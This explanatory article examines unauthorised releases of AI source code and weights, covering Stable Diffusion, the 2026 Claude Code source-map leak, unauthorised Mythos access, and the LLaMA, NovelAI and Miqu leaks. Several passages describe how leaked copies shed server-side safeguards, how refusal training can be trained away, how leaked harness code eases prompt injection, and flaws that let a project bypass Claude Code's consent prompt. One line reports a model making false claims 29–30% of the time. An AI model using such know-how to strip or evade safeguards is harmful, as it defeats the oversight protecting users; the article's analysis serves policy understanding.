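# Releasing an AI system's source code without authorisation: the governance and safety problems it creates

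## What does it mean to release an AI system's code without authorisation?

An AI system is released without authorisation when its source code, its trained model or both become public without the owner having decided to publish them. Source code is the human-readable text from which programmers build software. In an AI system, it includes the programs that train and run the model and the software around it. The trained model is a separate, large file of numbers called weights, which no programmer wrote. People call the loss of either a "leak", but someone who obtains only the code can do very different things from someone who obtains the weights.

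Most companies with the strongest models keep them on computers they control and let customers use them through a website or a programming interface. The company can then decide who uses the model, watch for misuse, change the safeguards or close an account. If someone publishes the model's weights, the company loses this control. If someone publishes only the code, the company usually keeps it, though the code can expose how the system works.

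### The parts of an AI system

One example is Stable Diffusion, a program that turns written descriptions into pictures, whose developers published both its code and its weights in August 2022. The High Court's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), an English case about copyright and trade marks, describes in detail how the program works.

Work on such a model begins with training code. The weights start as random values, and the training code repeatedly passes data through the network, adjusting the weights a little each time, until the output meets a target that the engineers have set. The model can then run without the training code or the training data. Someone who had the training code but not the weights would have to repeat the whole process. Stable Diffusion's training used images drawn from a catalogue of 5.85 billion links with captions, and it ran on a cluster of cloud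 computers that the British company Stability AI funded.

The weights hold what the model has learned, and the model cannot run without them. It also needs inference code, the program that loads the weights, takes in the user's request and calculates the answer. People other than the model's owner can write this code. In 2022, users could run the same Stable Diffusion weights with inference code from GitHub, a site for sharing code, or with a separate software library run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. An outsider with leaked weights and no inference code still needs such a program, but a competent programmer who knows the model's structure can write one.

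A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. The harness is the software that gives the model instructions, tools, memory and permission checks, so that the model can take actions such as opening files or running commands. Without a harness, the model still runs but can do much less in practice. A harness needs a model to do anything, but that model can come from a different company.

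Standing instructions, often called the system prompt, are text the operator places in front of every conversation. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as pre-written constraints on how the model responds. They are one of the start-up safeguards, the protections an operator loads when starting the system. Anyone who starts a copy can leave them out, and the model will still run.

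Server-side safeguards, such as misuse monitoring, filters on requests and answers, and account bans, run on the developer's own computers, so a copy of the system does not include them. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found people misusing Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News notes that this was possible partly because Claude runs on a system that Anthropic oversees. Two weeks before Stable Diffusion's public release, Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, warned in a chat quoted by the High Court of Justice that somebody might use the open model without safeguards to produce horrible images that the hosted service would have filtered out. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and a copy of the weights includes the effects of that training, but whoever holds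 the copy can train them away.

### The definition and the routes

Unauthorised release means making code or weights public, by accident or on purpose, when the owner has not decided to do so. That decision includes when to release them, to whom and on what terms. On 10 August 2022, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* announced a first stage for researchers only, with a public release to follow, which came on 22 August. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August, records that the model had reportedly leaked on the message board 4chan before its release date, and that users there made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it. If the report is right, this was an unauthorised release of a model that its developers were about to give away, so they lost little beyond control of the timing.

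Code or weights can get out in several ways, and the person who makes the decision differs from one to the next.

- **Packaging error.** A company ships software to its customers and includes files that it meant to keep, as Anthropic did with the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. Nobody decides to publish. The company is responsible for its own mistake, but people who copy the files and repost them make a decision of their own, and the accident gives them no licence to do it.
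- **Insider.** An employee or contractor with legitimate access decides to publish. The insider answers for breaking a duty of confidence. The owner answers for how many people could have done the same.
- **Licensee who breaks the terms.** The owner hands a copy to an outsider for a limited purpose, and the outsider publishes it. Meta's language model LLaMA became public in 2023 soon after the company began to share it with approved researchers. The licensee is at fault, but the owner chose to let control rest on a promise. When many people hold copies, the owner may never learn who broke it: the database entry on Stable Diffusion does not identify a leaker.
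- **Theft followed by publication.** An intruder takes the files and then posts them. Both decisions are the thief's, and the owner's share of the responsibility lies in the quality of its security.

Under English law, a company can help develop and launch an AI model without being its publisher. Getty Images, a picture agency, wanted to hold Stability AI liable for versions 1.1 to 1.4 of Stable Diffusion, which had appeared on pages belonging to CompVis, a university research group in Munich. Stability had paid for the computing, taken part in the development, announced the launch and linked to the pages. The High Court of Justice found that none of this made Stability the publisher of the files on those pages, and that the links merely directed people to them. The ruling is narrow because it concerned direct liability for infringing intellectual property, and Getty had expressly given up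 any claim that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis. A court could well have more grounds for holding a leaker's accomplices liable.

### What falls outside the definition

A model is called open-weight when its owner deliberately publishes the weights. If the source code is public too, people also call the model open source, as with Moonshot's Kimi. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper, and that some companies control your dealings with it while others let you take it home. A leaked copy can be taken home too, and it has the same abilities as a deliberately published one. But the owner of an open-weight model can test it before release, document its faults and choose the conditions, none of which a leaker has to do. CompVis, for example, published Stable Diffusion with a description of its limitations and a licence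 that restricted harmful uses, and advised against building products on the weights without further safety mechanisms.

Theft without publication is also a different problem. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model's weights and keeps them, only one new party has them, though perhaps a very capable one, and the owner may never find out. The public gets neither tools for misuse nor material for study. The theft becomes an unauthorised release if the thief publishes the files.

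Distillation reproduces some of a model's abilities without copying its code or weights. Someone sends the model many requests, collects the answers and trains another model to imitate them, which produces a new set of weights. The owner's terms of use may forbid this.

Unauthorised use of a hosted system is the case most easily confused with a leak. In a clear example, Bloomberg reported on 21 April 2026 that a small group had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had announced the model but offered it only to selected partners such as Apple, Amazon and Cisco, and considered it powerful enough to enable dangerous cyberattacks. The group's members belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord for gathering information about unreleased AI models, and according to The Next Web they gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

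The group gained access on the day of the announcement. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, one member worked as a contractor for Anthropic and had access credentials, which the group combined with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up. The leaked information included details of Anthropic's past practices, which the group used to guess the model's location, as Fortune (2026) relayed. Its members reportedly built simple websites with Mythos and carried out no attacks. Bloomberg's source said that they could also access several other unreleased Anthropic models. In a statement of 22 April, printed in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*, Anthropic said that it was investigating and had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its outside vendors or affected its own systems.

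Nothing in these accounts suggests that the group obtained Mythos's weights or source code, although some people called the incident a leak. The group sent requests to a model on somebody else's computers, and could do so only while the credentials worked. The owner could end this access, but not necessarily quickly, since the group still had it when Bloomberg published. A company can also cut off some users and not others, as happened two months later. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that after a United States export order in June, other versions of Mythos shut down and the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost its access, while early testers including Cisco and the security firm Dragos kept the preview. No company can do this with published weights, because people who have downloaded them don't need an account to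 use them.

### A disputed case: Stable Diffusion 1.5

The definition assumes that someone can identify the owner, but in October 2022 it was unclear who owned Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway, whose researcher Patrick Esser had helped to develop Stable Diffusion, put version 1.5 on Hugging Face for anyone to download, and Stability AI asked the site to take it down. The Hugging Face employee julien-c made the request public in *Report: Legal issue(s)* and wrote that Stability had described the model as a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face added that it did not know what agreements the two companies had, if any. It flagged the page as disputed, reserved the right to disable it later and asked both companies to explain themselves in public.

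Runway's chief executive replied in the same discussion that there had been no breach. According to Runway, Esser and Robin Rombach of the university in Munich had developed the model, version 1.5 continued their work, and Stability had made a "compute donation" for the retraining. Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the matter.

Several documents support Runway's case. The licence for versions 1.1 to 1.4 names "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors" as the copyright owners, with no mention of Stability. Stability AI's own announcement in August 2022 credited Esser and Rombach with leading the project. Björn Ommer, the professor in charge of the Munich research, told Forbes that, as far as he knew, Stability had not heard of the work when the researchers created it, according to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023). Stability's founder,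 Emad Mostaque, replied that the company had repeatedly and publicly described itself as a collaborator on the first release.

This evidence doesn't establish who had the right to publish version 1.5. Stability may have attached conditions to the use of its computers for retraining, but no agreement between the companies surfaced in the exchange. One anonymous commenter in the julien-c discussion argued that the question hardly mattered, because the earlier versions carried an irrevocable licence that let anyone distribute models derived from them. But permission to distribute derived models does not oblige their makers to hand them over. The withdrawal doesn't prove much either, since a company may drop a sound claim to avoid bad publicity. The High Court of Justice called version 1.5 "unofficial" in passing but did not rule on it, because Getty had removed it from the case.

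On the evidence, version 1.5 looks more like a release by one of several rightful developers than a leak, though a private contract could change that conclusion. The difference affects how hosts respond. Hugging Face left the disputed page up with a warning, but its notice *Access to this model has been disabled* shows that it shut another repository at Stability's request, over content that matched the company's alleged intellectual property. Partners who build a model together can avoid the problem only by agreeing beforehand who may publish it. In November 2022 Stability released version 2.0, which its developers had trained from scratch, on its own pages under a licence that listed the company as a copyright owner.

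The companies' dispute over authorisation made no difference to people who downloaded version 1.5, because the weights ran equally well whichever company was right. What a release newly allows outsiders to do depends on which files are public. Authorisation determines who is to blame and who can demand that the files be removed.

| What leaked | What an outsider can then do | What the outsider still lacks |
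|---|---|---|
| Code only | Study the design, look for security flaws, connect a leaked harness to another model, or train a new model with leaked training code | The owner's trained model |
| Weights only | Run the model on suitable hardware with inference code from elsewhere, and train it further | The owner's harness and training methods |
| Code and weights | Run, alter and extend the system much as its owner could, without the owner's supervision | The owner's computing power, staff and any data that did not leak |

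## What can outsiders do with leaked code alone?

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Outsiders got the harness but not the model weights. They could study the design, read about unreleased features and look for security flaws. Criminals also used the excitement about the leak to spread malware. Training code, which was not part of this leak, would be of little use to most people but very valuable to a few.

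### How Claude Code leaked

Claude Code reads and edits files on a programmer's computer and runs commands there, while the Claude model that directs it stays on remote servers. Anthropic distributes the tool through npm, a public software registry. Before publishing a program this way, developers usually put the source code through a bundler, which packs it into dense files, removes the comments and shortens the descriptive names. The resulting code works just as well but is hard for people to read.

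A source map links each piece of the packed program to the original line it came from, so engineers can trace an error to code they recognise. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) compares the published program to a finished dish and the source code to its recipe. Anyone with a complete source map has the source code, so companies normally keep these files private.

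Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code shipped with a 59.8-megabyte source map. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* explains that Anthropic's bundler, Bun, makes source maps unless developers switch them off. The package's list of excluded files did not cover them. The map also pointed to an archive in Anthropic's cloud storage, from which anyone could download the complete source code. *Anthropic Goes Open Source* (aicentral, 2026) suggests that a known bug in Bun may have contributed, but this remains unconfirmed. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, blamed a manual release step that "should have been better automated", according to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*.

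Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, spotted the file and had posted a download link on X by 4:23 a.m. US Eastern time (VentureBeat, 2026). Within hours the post had more than 21 million views, according to Quartz. Programmers put copies on GitHub, where others copied, or forked, them. Anthropic withdrew the package promptly, but people had already forked the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. The security firm Zscaler later found copies with over 82,000 forks and reported that the code remained in hundreds of public repositories, although Anthropic had sent takedown notices.

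Anthropic had made the same mistake in February 2025, when it withdrew an early version of Claude Code that had exposed its original code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). InfoQ's article describes the 2026 leak as reportedly the third of its kind. The discrepancy may come from how people count the earlier releases, since Noqta (2026), a small company's blog, lists two versions from 2025 that contained source maps.

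Anthropic called the 2026 leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, told Nolan that someone had apparently taken a shortcut around the company's normal checks on software releases. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. Paz also said that large companies require several checks before code goes out, and that Anthropic did not seem to have such a process.

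Paz's second criticism fits Cherny's account better than the first does. If the release depended on a manual step and had no automatic check for source maps, an employee could have followed the whole procedure and still published the file. Anthropic's denial would then be true, but a poor defence for a company that had experienced the same failure a year earlier. InfoQ lists simple precautions, such as a trial run that shows which files a package will contain. Cherny said that such mistakes are never one person's fault and blamed "the process, the culture, or the infra".

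### What the files contained

The leak contained about 512,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. The code included about 40 tools the model can call, each with its own permission check, and a component of about 46,000 lines that manages requests to the model. Other parts let one agent split a job among several helpers and keep notes between sessions. The files also contained the software's standing instructions.

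The files did not contain model weights, and Anthropic said they exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. An outsider still needed a Claude account or another company's model to use the leaked harness.

Outsiders could already get some of the material before the leak. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that anyone could find the standing instructions as plain text in the published program, along with the packed version of the code. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). But the leak added the original names, the engineers' comments and the file structure, which make half a million lines far easier to understand.

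The leak also exposed work in progress. Developers often build a feature behind a flag, a switch in the code that they leave off until the feature is ready. *Inside Claude Code* notes that several unannounced features sat behind flags that were off in the published build. A bundler can drop such code from the finished program, so someone who took apart the published build might never have seen it.

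### Copying the design

A rival can learn from a harness how another company solved problems they share. One such problem is memory, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and a long session fills that space with old material. Claude Code always keeps a short index in the model's view. Each line of the index is about 150 characters long and points to a file of notes, which the tool opens only when the model needs it. The tool can search the full records of earlier sessions but does not load them whole. VentureBeat adds that the agent changes the index only after successfully writing a file, and that it has instructions to treat its memory as a hint and check it against the actual code.

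Shrivastava reports in *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* that a South Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used an AI tool to rebuild the leaked code's core design in another programming language within hours. According to aicentral, developers in China published detailed analyses of the code, although Anthropic's policy bars them from using Claude. VentureBeat concluded that competitors could now build similar agents "with a fraction of the R&D budget".

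There is evidence that harnesses copy one another, but it does not clearly show that the leak was the source. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding tools in July, using a "circulated source snapshot" for Claude Code, presumably the leaked files. It found that OpenAI's Codex had adopted Claude Code's terms for hooks, which are commands that users set to run at certain moments, and could import a user's Claude Code sessions. Another tool, OpenHands, could read Claude Code's plugins. These changes appeared between April and July, after the leak. But users write hooks and plugins themselves, so a competitor could have learned the formats from the ordinary product.

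The same study gives reason to doubt that a large harness provides much advantage over competitors. It includes Mini-SWE-Agent, a harness of about 100 lines, whose developers report scores on a standard software repair test in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is loose, since developers tested their own systems with different models at different times. Barbaste and colleagues found that the larger harnesses mainly add safety, error recovery, cost control and room for extensions. A company selling to businesses needs these features, and could save some engineering time by reading how Anthropic built them.

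A good harness can still improve results. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which software automatically revised a very simple harness until it solved 71.9% of the tasks in the same repair test. The gains came from better tools, long-term memory and the software connecting the parts. Changes to the standing instructions alone did not help. The improved harness also worked with other families of models. A rival could therefore benefit from Claude Code's design without having Claude, but the experiment also shows that it is possible to get a good design without leaked code.

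Rivals also had code they could use lawfully. OpenAI had already published parts of its coding agent, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* (2026), and seven of the eleven systems in the July study were open source. The leak probably saved competitors time on work they could have done anyway. VentureBeat's claim that it levelled the field is stronger than this evidence supports.

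### Reading the company's plans

In Axios' view, the new information was Anthropic's roadmap for longer tasks without supervision, deeper memory and more cooperation among agents. aicentral counted 44 feature flags, about 20 of them for features that Anthropic had built but not shipped. One, called KAIROS, would let Claude Code keep working in the background. A related process would merge duplicate notes in its memory and remove contradictions while the user was away. A competitor could start on similar features before Anthropic announced its own.

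The code also named future models, including Opus 4.7, according to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* (2026). Anthropic did later release a model of that name. Another name, Capybara, was harder to interpret. InfoQ took it to be a variant of Claude 4.6, but a draft announcement described by Nolan presented it as a new tier of model, larger and more capable than Opus.

Engineers noted in code comments that the eighth version of Capybara made false claims 29–30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the fourth. VentureBeat considered such figures invaluable to competitors. They show where Anthropic was having trouble, but they mean little to someone who doesn't know the test behind them. Such information also goes out of date quickly. By October 2026, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces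 commoditization risks*, so a list of planned features from March had lost much of its value by then.

### Looking for security flaws

Source code helps people find flaws in a program, whether to repair or exploit them. Flaws in a coding agent can be especially serious because the agent has permission to change files and run commands. Within days of the leak, someone publicly reported a critical flaw in Claude Code, which Trend Micro took as proof that people were analysing the exposed files.

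Researchers had found serious flaws without the leaked source, although the timing of the later discovery suggests the leak may have played a part. In February 2026, the security company Check Point disclosed weaknesses that could let a malicious software project bypass Claude Code's request for the user's consent, as eWeek noted. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Anthropic patched them. The leak may have made the later discovery quicker, or it may only have drawn more people to look.

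Several commentators worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page, hoping the model will follow them. The leaked files show the wording of Claude Code's standing instructions and where its defences are applied, so an attacker has less to guess. Paz told Nolan that details of how the tool communicates with Anthropic's internal systems could also help skilled attackers work around safeguards. Both warnings are plausible, but neither cited an attack that used the leaked code.

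The more a defence relies on secrecy, the more a leak weakens it. Claude Code inserted fake tool descriptions into the data so that rivals recording the exchanges to distil the model would collect bad training material. Trend Micro warns that rivals can now recognise and remove the fakes. A permission check that stops dangerous commands loses less when outsiders can read it, unless it has a hidden flaw. Anthropic can also fix the harness and send users an update, and the leak did not affect its server-side safeguards.

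### Fake copies with malware

The clearest harm to outsiders came from criminals who did not need the leaked code. Within 24 hours of the leak, they were offering fake copies on GitHub. Some promised an "unlocked" version of the tool, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026). Opening the download installed one program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and another that let criminals route internet traffic through the victim's computer. Some of the fake pages appeared near the top of Google's results for searches about the leak.

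The criminals had been running this operation since at least February 2026, using more than 25 software brands as bait. The leak gave them a new and very popular name to use. Trend Micro searched GitHub for repositories created within a week of the leak that matched related keywords. It found 104 and confirmed that two distributed malware.

Two malicious pages could still reach many people. Santos, in *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign*, recorded 1,060 forks of one fake repository and at least 533 downloads of its latest malicious file by 7 April. The number of victims is unknown, because some downloads may have come from researchers and a download does not always lead to an infection. Trend Micro found in a follow-up that after GitHub blocked the account behind the first fake, the operator continued under an almost identical name.

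Another attack on the same day was unrelated to the leak. For about three hours, npm carried infected versions of a component that Claude Code uses, and anyone who installed or updated the tool through npm in that time may have picked one up. VentureBeat judged this the most immediate danger to users.

### Signs of commercial harm

VentureBeat described the leak as "a strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property" from a product that was bringing in $2.5 billion a year. Axios expected it to educate competitors but not to sink Anthropic. The company's later results fit Axios's view better. Yeni Şafak, citing documents for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, reports that revenue grew by about 145% in the second quarter of 2026, the first full quarter after the leak.

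Growth then fell to about 45% in the third quarter. Yeni Şafak links the slowdown to falling prices and competition, including from open-weight models that trailed closed ones by only about four months. OpenAI had cut its prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi mainly blames a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Neither explanation depends on the leaked harness.

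These figures cannot rule out a loss, because nobody knows how fast revenue would have grown without the leak. A competitor that used the files to build a feature sooner would have little reason to say so. Anthropic's October filing does warn investors that hackers or insiders could get hold of its models and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But any damage from the March leak was too small to stand out in the company's sales, which more than doubled in the following quarter.

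### What leaked training code is worth

Anyone who obtains training code must still train the model. That takes a large collection of suitable data, which developers normally store separately from the code, and computing power that few organisations can afford. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Only part of such spending goes on training, since the company also has to run its models for customers.

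Outsiders also need skilled engineers to adapt the code and notice when training goes wrong. The code may depend on particular chips, a particular network connecting them, and other internal software that did not leak. AI tools reduce this work, as the overnight rewrite of Claude Code suggests. But a programmer can test a rewritten harness like Claude Code in minutes, while a mistake in a training run may only show up after weeks of expensive computing.

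Leaked code can save a great deal of experimenting for a laboratory that already has data, computers and skilled staff. It shows which settings another developer chose, the order in which the model received different kinds of data, and how the engineers kept thousands of chips working together. Comments may also record what failed. The most valuable part may be a single algorithmic insight that takes up a few lines. An engineer who understands it can reproduce it from memory, so the laboratory keeps the benefit even if it deletes the leaked files.

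Suppose that training a model to a certain standard costs $100 million in computing, and that leaked code reveals a method that halves this cost. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the method's value depends on who receives it.

| Recipient | Computing budget | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $5,000 | Has one 20,000th of the cost | Has one 10,000th of the cost |
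| Start-up | $60 million | Cannot afford the model | Can train it, with $10 million left |
| Large laboratory | $1 billion a year | Can train ten such models a year | Can train twenty, or save $500 million on ten |

The hobbyist still cannot train the model. The method might help them train a very small one, but they could download a better open-weight model for free. The start-up can now afford to train a model that was previously too expensive. The laboratory saves the most money, and it saves again each time it trains a model. It could instead keep spending $1 billion and get results that would previously have cost $2 billion.

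In practice, the benefit would usually be smaller. A method that works for one company's model and data may do less for another's, and the laboratory would have to spend money on tests to find out. It might also have soon discovered the method itself. If it would have done so within six months, the leak saves the laboratory in the table half of its spending over that period, or $250 million, minus the cost of the tests. A laboratory that already knew the method would save nothing.

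## What changes when the trained model leaks too?

Developing a leading model takes billions of dollars, specialist staff and vast computing infrastructure. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that stolen weights could give others many of the same abilities without that expense. The thief could also run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Meta's language model LLaMA, whose weights leaked in 2023, illustrates how much less computing power it takes to run a trained model than to train one. According to Meta's paper on the model, training the largest version took about three weeks on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that one user ran that version on a single A100 after the leak.

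### The hardware needed to run a copy

A computer normally has to hold all of a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. LLaMA's largest version has 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes in the common format of two bytes per weight.

Users can shrink the model by quantisation, which rounds each weight so that it takes less space. Half a byte per weight can represent only 16 different values, but the model usually still works, with some loss of quality. The 65 billion weights then fill 32.5 gigabytes, and the computer needs some additional memory for the text it is processing.

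| Number of weights | Two bytes each | One byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion (smallest LLaMA) | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 65 billion (largest LLaMA) | 130 GB | 65 GB | 32.5 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

In 2023, the smallest LLaMA model at first needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics card memory, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*. That is about four bytes per weight. Over a weekend, researchers used quantisation to fit the model on an Nvidia RTX 3060, a mid-priced gaming card. Another user ran it on an ordinary desktop processor at several words a second. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-weight version on a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory. The same laptop could hold the largest version at half a byte per weight, but not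 at two bytes.

Few individuals own a machine that can run the largest models of 2026. Leading companies don't publish the size of their closed models, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, these would almost fill the 512 gigabytes of memory in Apple's best-equipped desktop computer that year. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,100 gigabytes, but costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

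People can also rent such a server by the hour, so many companies, universities and criminal groups could still run a leaked model of this size. But the firm that owns the server can close a renter's account, whereas someone who runs a small model at home doesn't depend on such a firm.

### How LLaMA leaked

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It published the inference code, the program that runs the model, under an open-source licence, but restricted access to the trained model's weights. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Meta licensed the weights only for non-commercial use, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to a company blog post quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. For about a week, only approved applicants could get the weights.

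On 2 March, a user called "llamanon" posted a link to the smallest and largest versions on the message board 4chan, according to Analytics India Magazine. Other reports date the leak to 3 March. The link was a torrent, which lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers instead of from a central site. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page to "save bandwidth", and included Meta's application form, apparently as a joke.

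The leaked files reportedly contained an identifier meant to reveal which recipient had shared them. Meta took no visible action against the leaker in the first few days, but it did send takedown notices to sites that hosted copies. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned users not to upload the weights.

Meta did not deny the leak. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. Vice called the leak the first public one of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta's approval process had controlled who received the first copies, but any recipient could make more.

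### What people built with it

The leak added only the trained weights to what Meta had already published, but that was enough to start a great deal of work. In March 2023, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that ran LLaMA with quantised weights on ordinary laptops. It replaced the inference code that Meta had written for specialised chips. The program later supported many other models and became one of the standard ways to run a language model at home.

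Others changed the model itself, usually by fine-tuning, which continues the training with a small set of new examples.

LLaMA needed this because its training had only taught it to continue text, so a user who typed a question might get an answer or several more questions. Stanford University researchers fine-tuned the smallest version on 52,000 instructions with sample answers, which they had generated with an OpenAI model, and called the result Alpaca. The team put the cost at under $600, most of it for the answers. The training took three hours on eight A100 chips.

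Fine-tuning soon required even less hardware. Low-rank adaptation, a method Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. In the smallest LLaMA, a typical block of weights is a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers. The method represents the change to that table as the product of two smaller tables, one of 4,096 × 8 and one of 8 × 4,096. Together these hold 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in the original. Hobbyists could therefore fine-tune the model on a single gaming card.

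At the end of March, a group of university researchers released Vicuna, which they made by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. To respect Meta's licence, they at first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Users had to add these to the original weights, which they could get with Meta's permission or from the unauthorised torrent.

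Some of this work did not depend on the leak. Stanford had access to LLaMA as a research institution, and kept Alpaca's weights private while it discussed the matter with Meta. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who turned LLaMA into a chatbot for Discord, said he had downloaded it legitimately. Approved researchers would probably have produced some fine-tuned models without the leak. The leak let far more people use and improve them, and a program such as llama.cpp would have had far fewer users if each had needed Meta's approval.

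In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download after accepting a licence that allowed most commercial use. People who wanted such a model then had little reason to look for the leaked one. Meta published later Llama models in a similar way. The leak may have shown the company how much outsiders would build if they had the model, but it's hard to know whether it changed Meta's mind. Meta had already shared earlier language models with researchers, and it released LLaMA more openly than its main competitors released their models.

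### Predicted and recorded harm

In 2023, commentators mostly expected people to use LLaMA for spam, fraud and disinformation. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* described spam and disinformation as "eminently possible" with the unmodified model, but said that adapting it to other harmful tasks would take a fair amount of skill. Cheap fine-tuning soon weakened the second claim.

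Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, because the public still had little access to LLaMA while any malicious person who looked for it could get it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more about abilities nobody had found yet. In his newsletter, he compared the spread of such models to "rolling the dice on someone discovering a genuinely dangerous feature".

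The recorded uses were much less serious. People got Ortega's chatbot to produce hate speech, and others used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. In a letter to Meta that June, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) mentioned the Tinder case and Stanford's public demonstration of Alpaca, which Stanford had withdrawn partly because it gave false information. They also pointed out that LLaMA would write a message from someone pretending to be a son in need of money, while ChatGPT refused. This shows that LLaMA would help with fraud, but it is not evidence that anyone had used it for that purpose.

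The senators had good reason to cite the worst cases they knew of, so their short list suggests that nobody had yet documented a serious case. But only three months had passed since the leak, and misuse of a private copy is hard to detect. The model runs on the user's own computer, so Meta has no record of the requests. A fraudulent email doesn't normally show which model wrote it, and a victim or police officer may not suspect that a model was involved.

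If ten fraud schemes had used LLaMA, and investigators had a one in twenty chance of identifying the model in each, the chance that they would miss it every time would be about 60% (0.95^10). With a hundred schemes, it would be below 1%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a lack of recorded cases is better evidence against widespread harm than against a few serious incidents, and that it is evidence against either only if someone was looking.

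The lack of records is also not a reason to assume hidden harm, since LLaMA may not have been very useful to criminals. Early users found it less polished than ChatGPT, which people had already misused for malware and fraud despite its safeguards. We can infer little from the LLaMA leak about what would happen if someone published the weights of a leading model from 2026, which could do many things that LLaMA could not.

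### NovelAI and Miqu

Owners have reacted to leaks in very different ways. In October 2022, an intruder broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, a subscription service that generates stories and anime-style pictures, and copies of its models and software spread online. The picture model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion with about a billion weights, small enough to run on a gaming graphics card.

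In a takedown notice to GitHub dated 30 November, Anlatan (2022), the company behind the service, complained that it had caught the same user distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. The user's repository linked to the leaked files and contained a copy of Hydra, part of the software that ran Anlatan's service. Its name included "lowvram", which suggests a version for graphics cards with little memory. The notice also listed 23 forks of the repository. Since both the code and the weights had leaked, people could reproduce much of what Anlatan's subscribers were paying for.

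The French company Mistral was far more relaxed in January 2024, when someone using the name "Miqu Dev" posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. The Decoder reported that in users' early tests, the model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, on most tasks. On one test, only OpenAI's GPT-4 scored higher.

Some people suspected Mistral of leaking the model for publicity. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mistral had made the model by further training Meta's published Llama 2, and had since moved on to better models. Mensch left a comment on Hugging Face suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", according to VentureBeat, but did not ask the site to remove the files.

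The copy that Mistral had given the customer was quantised, meaning its weights were rounded to save space, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file. At half a byte each, the model's 70 billion weights would fill about 35 gigabytes. Another user soon converted them back to a larger format, which makes fine-tuning easier, but this could not restore the detail lost in rounding, so the public never got the full-quality model.

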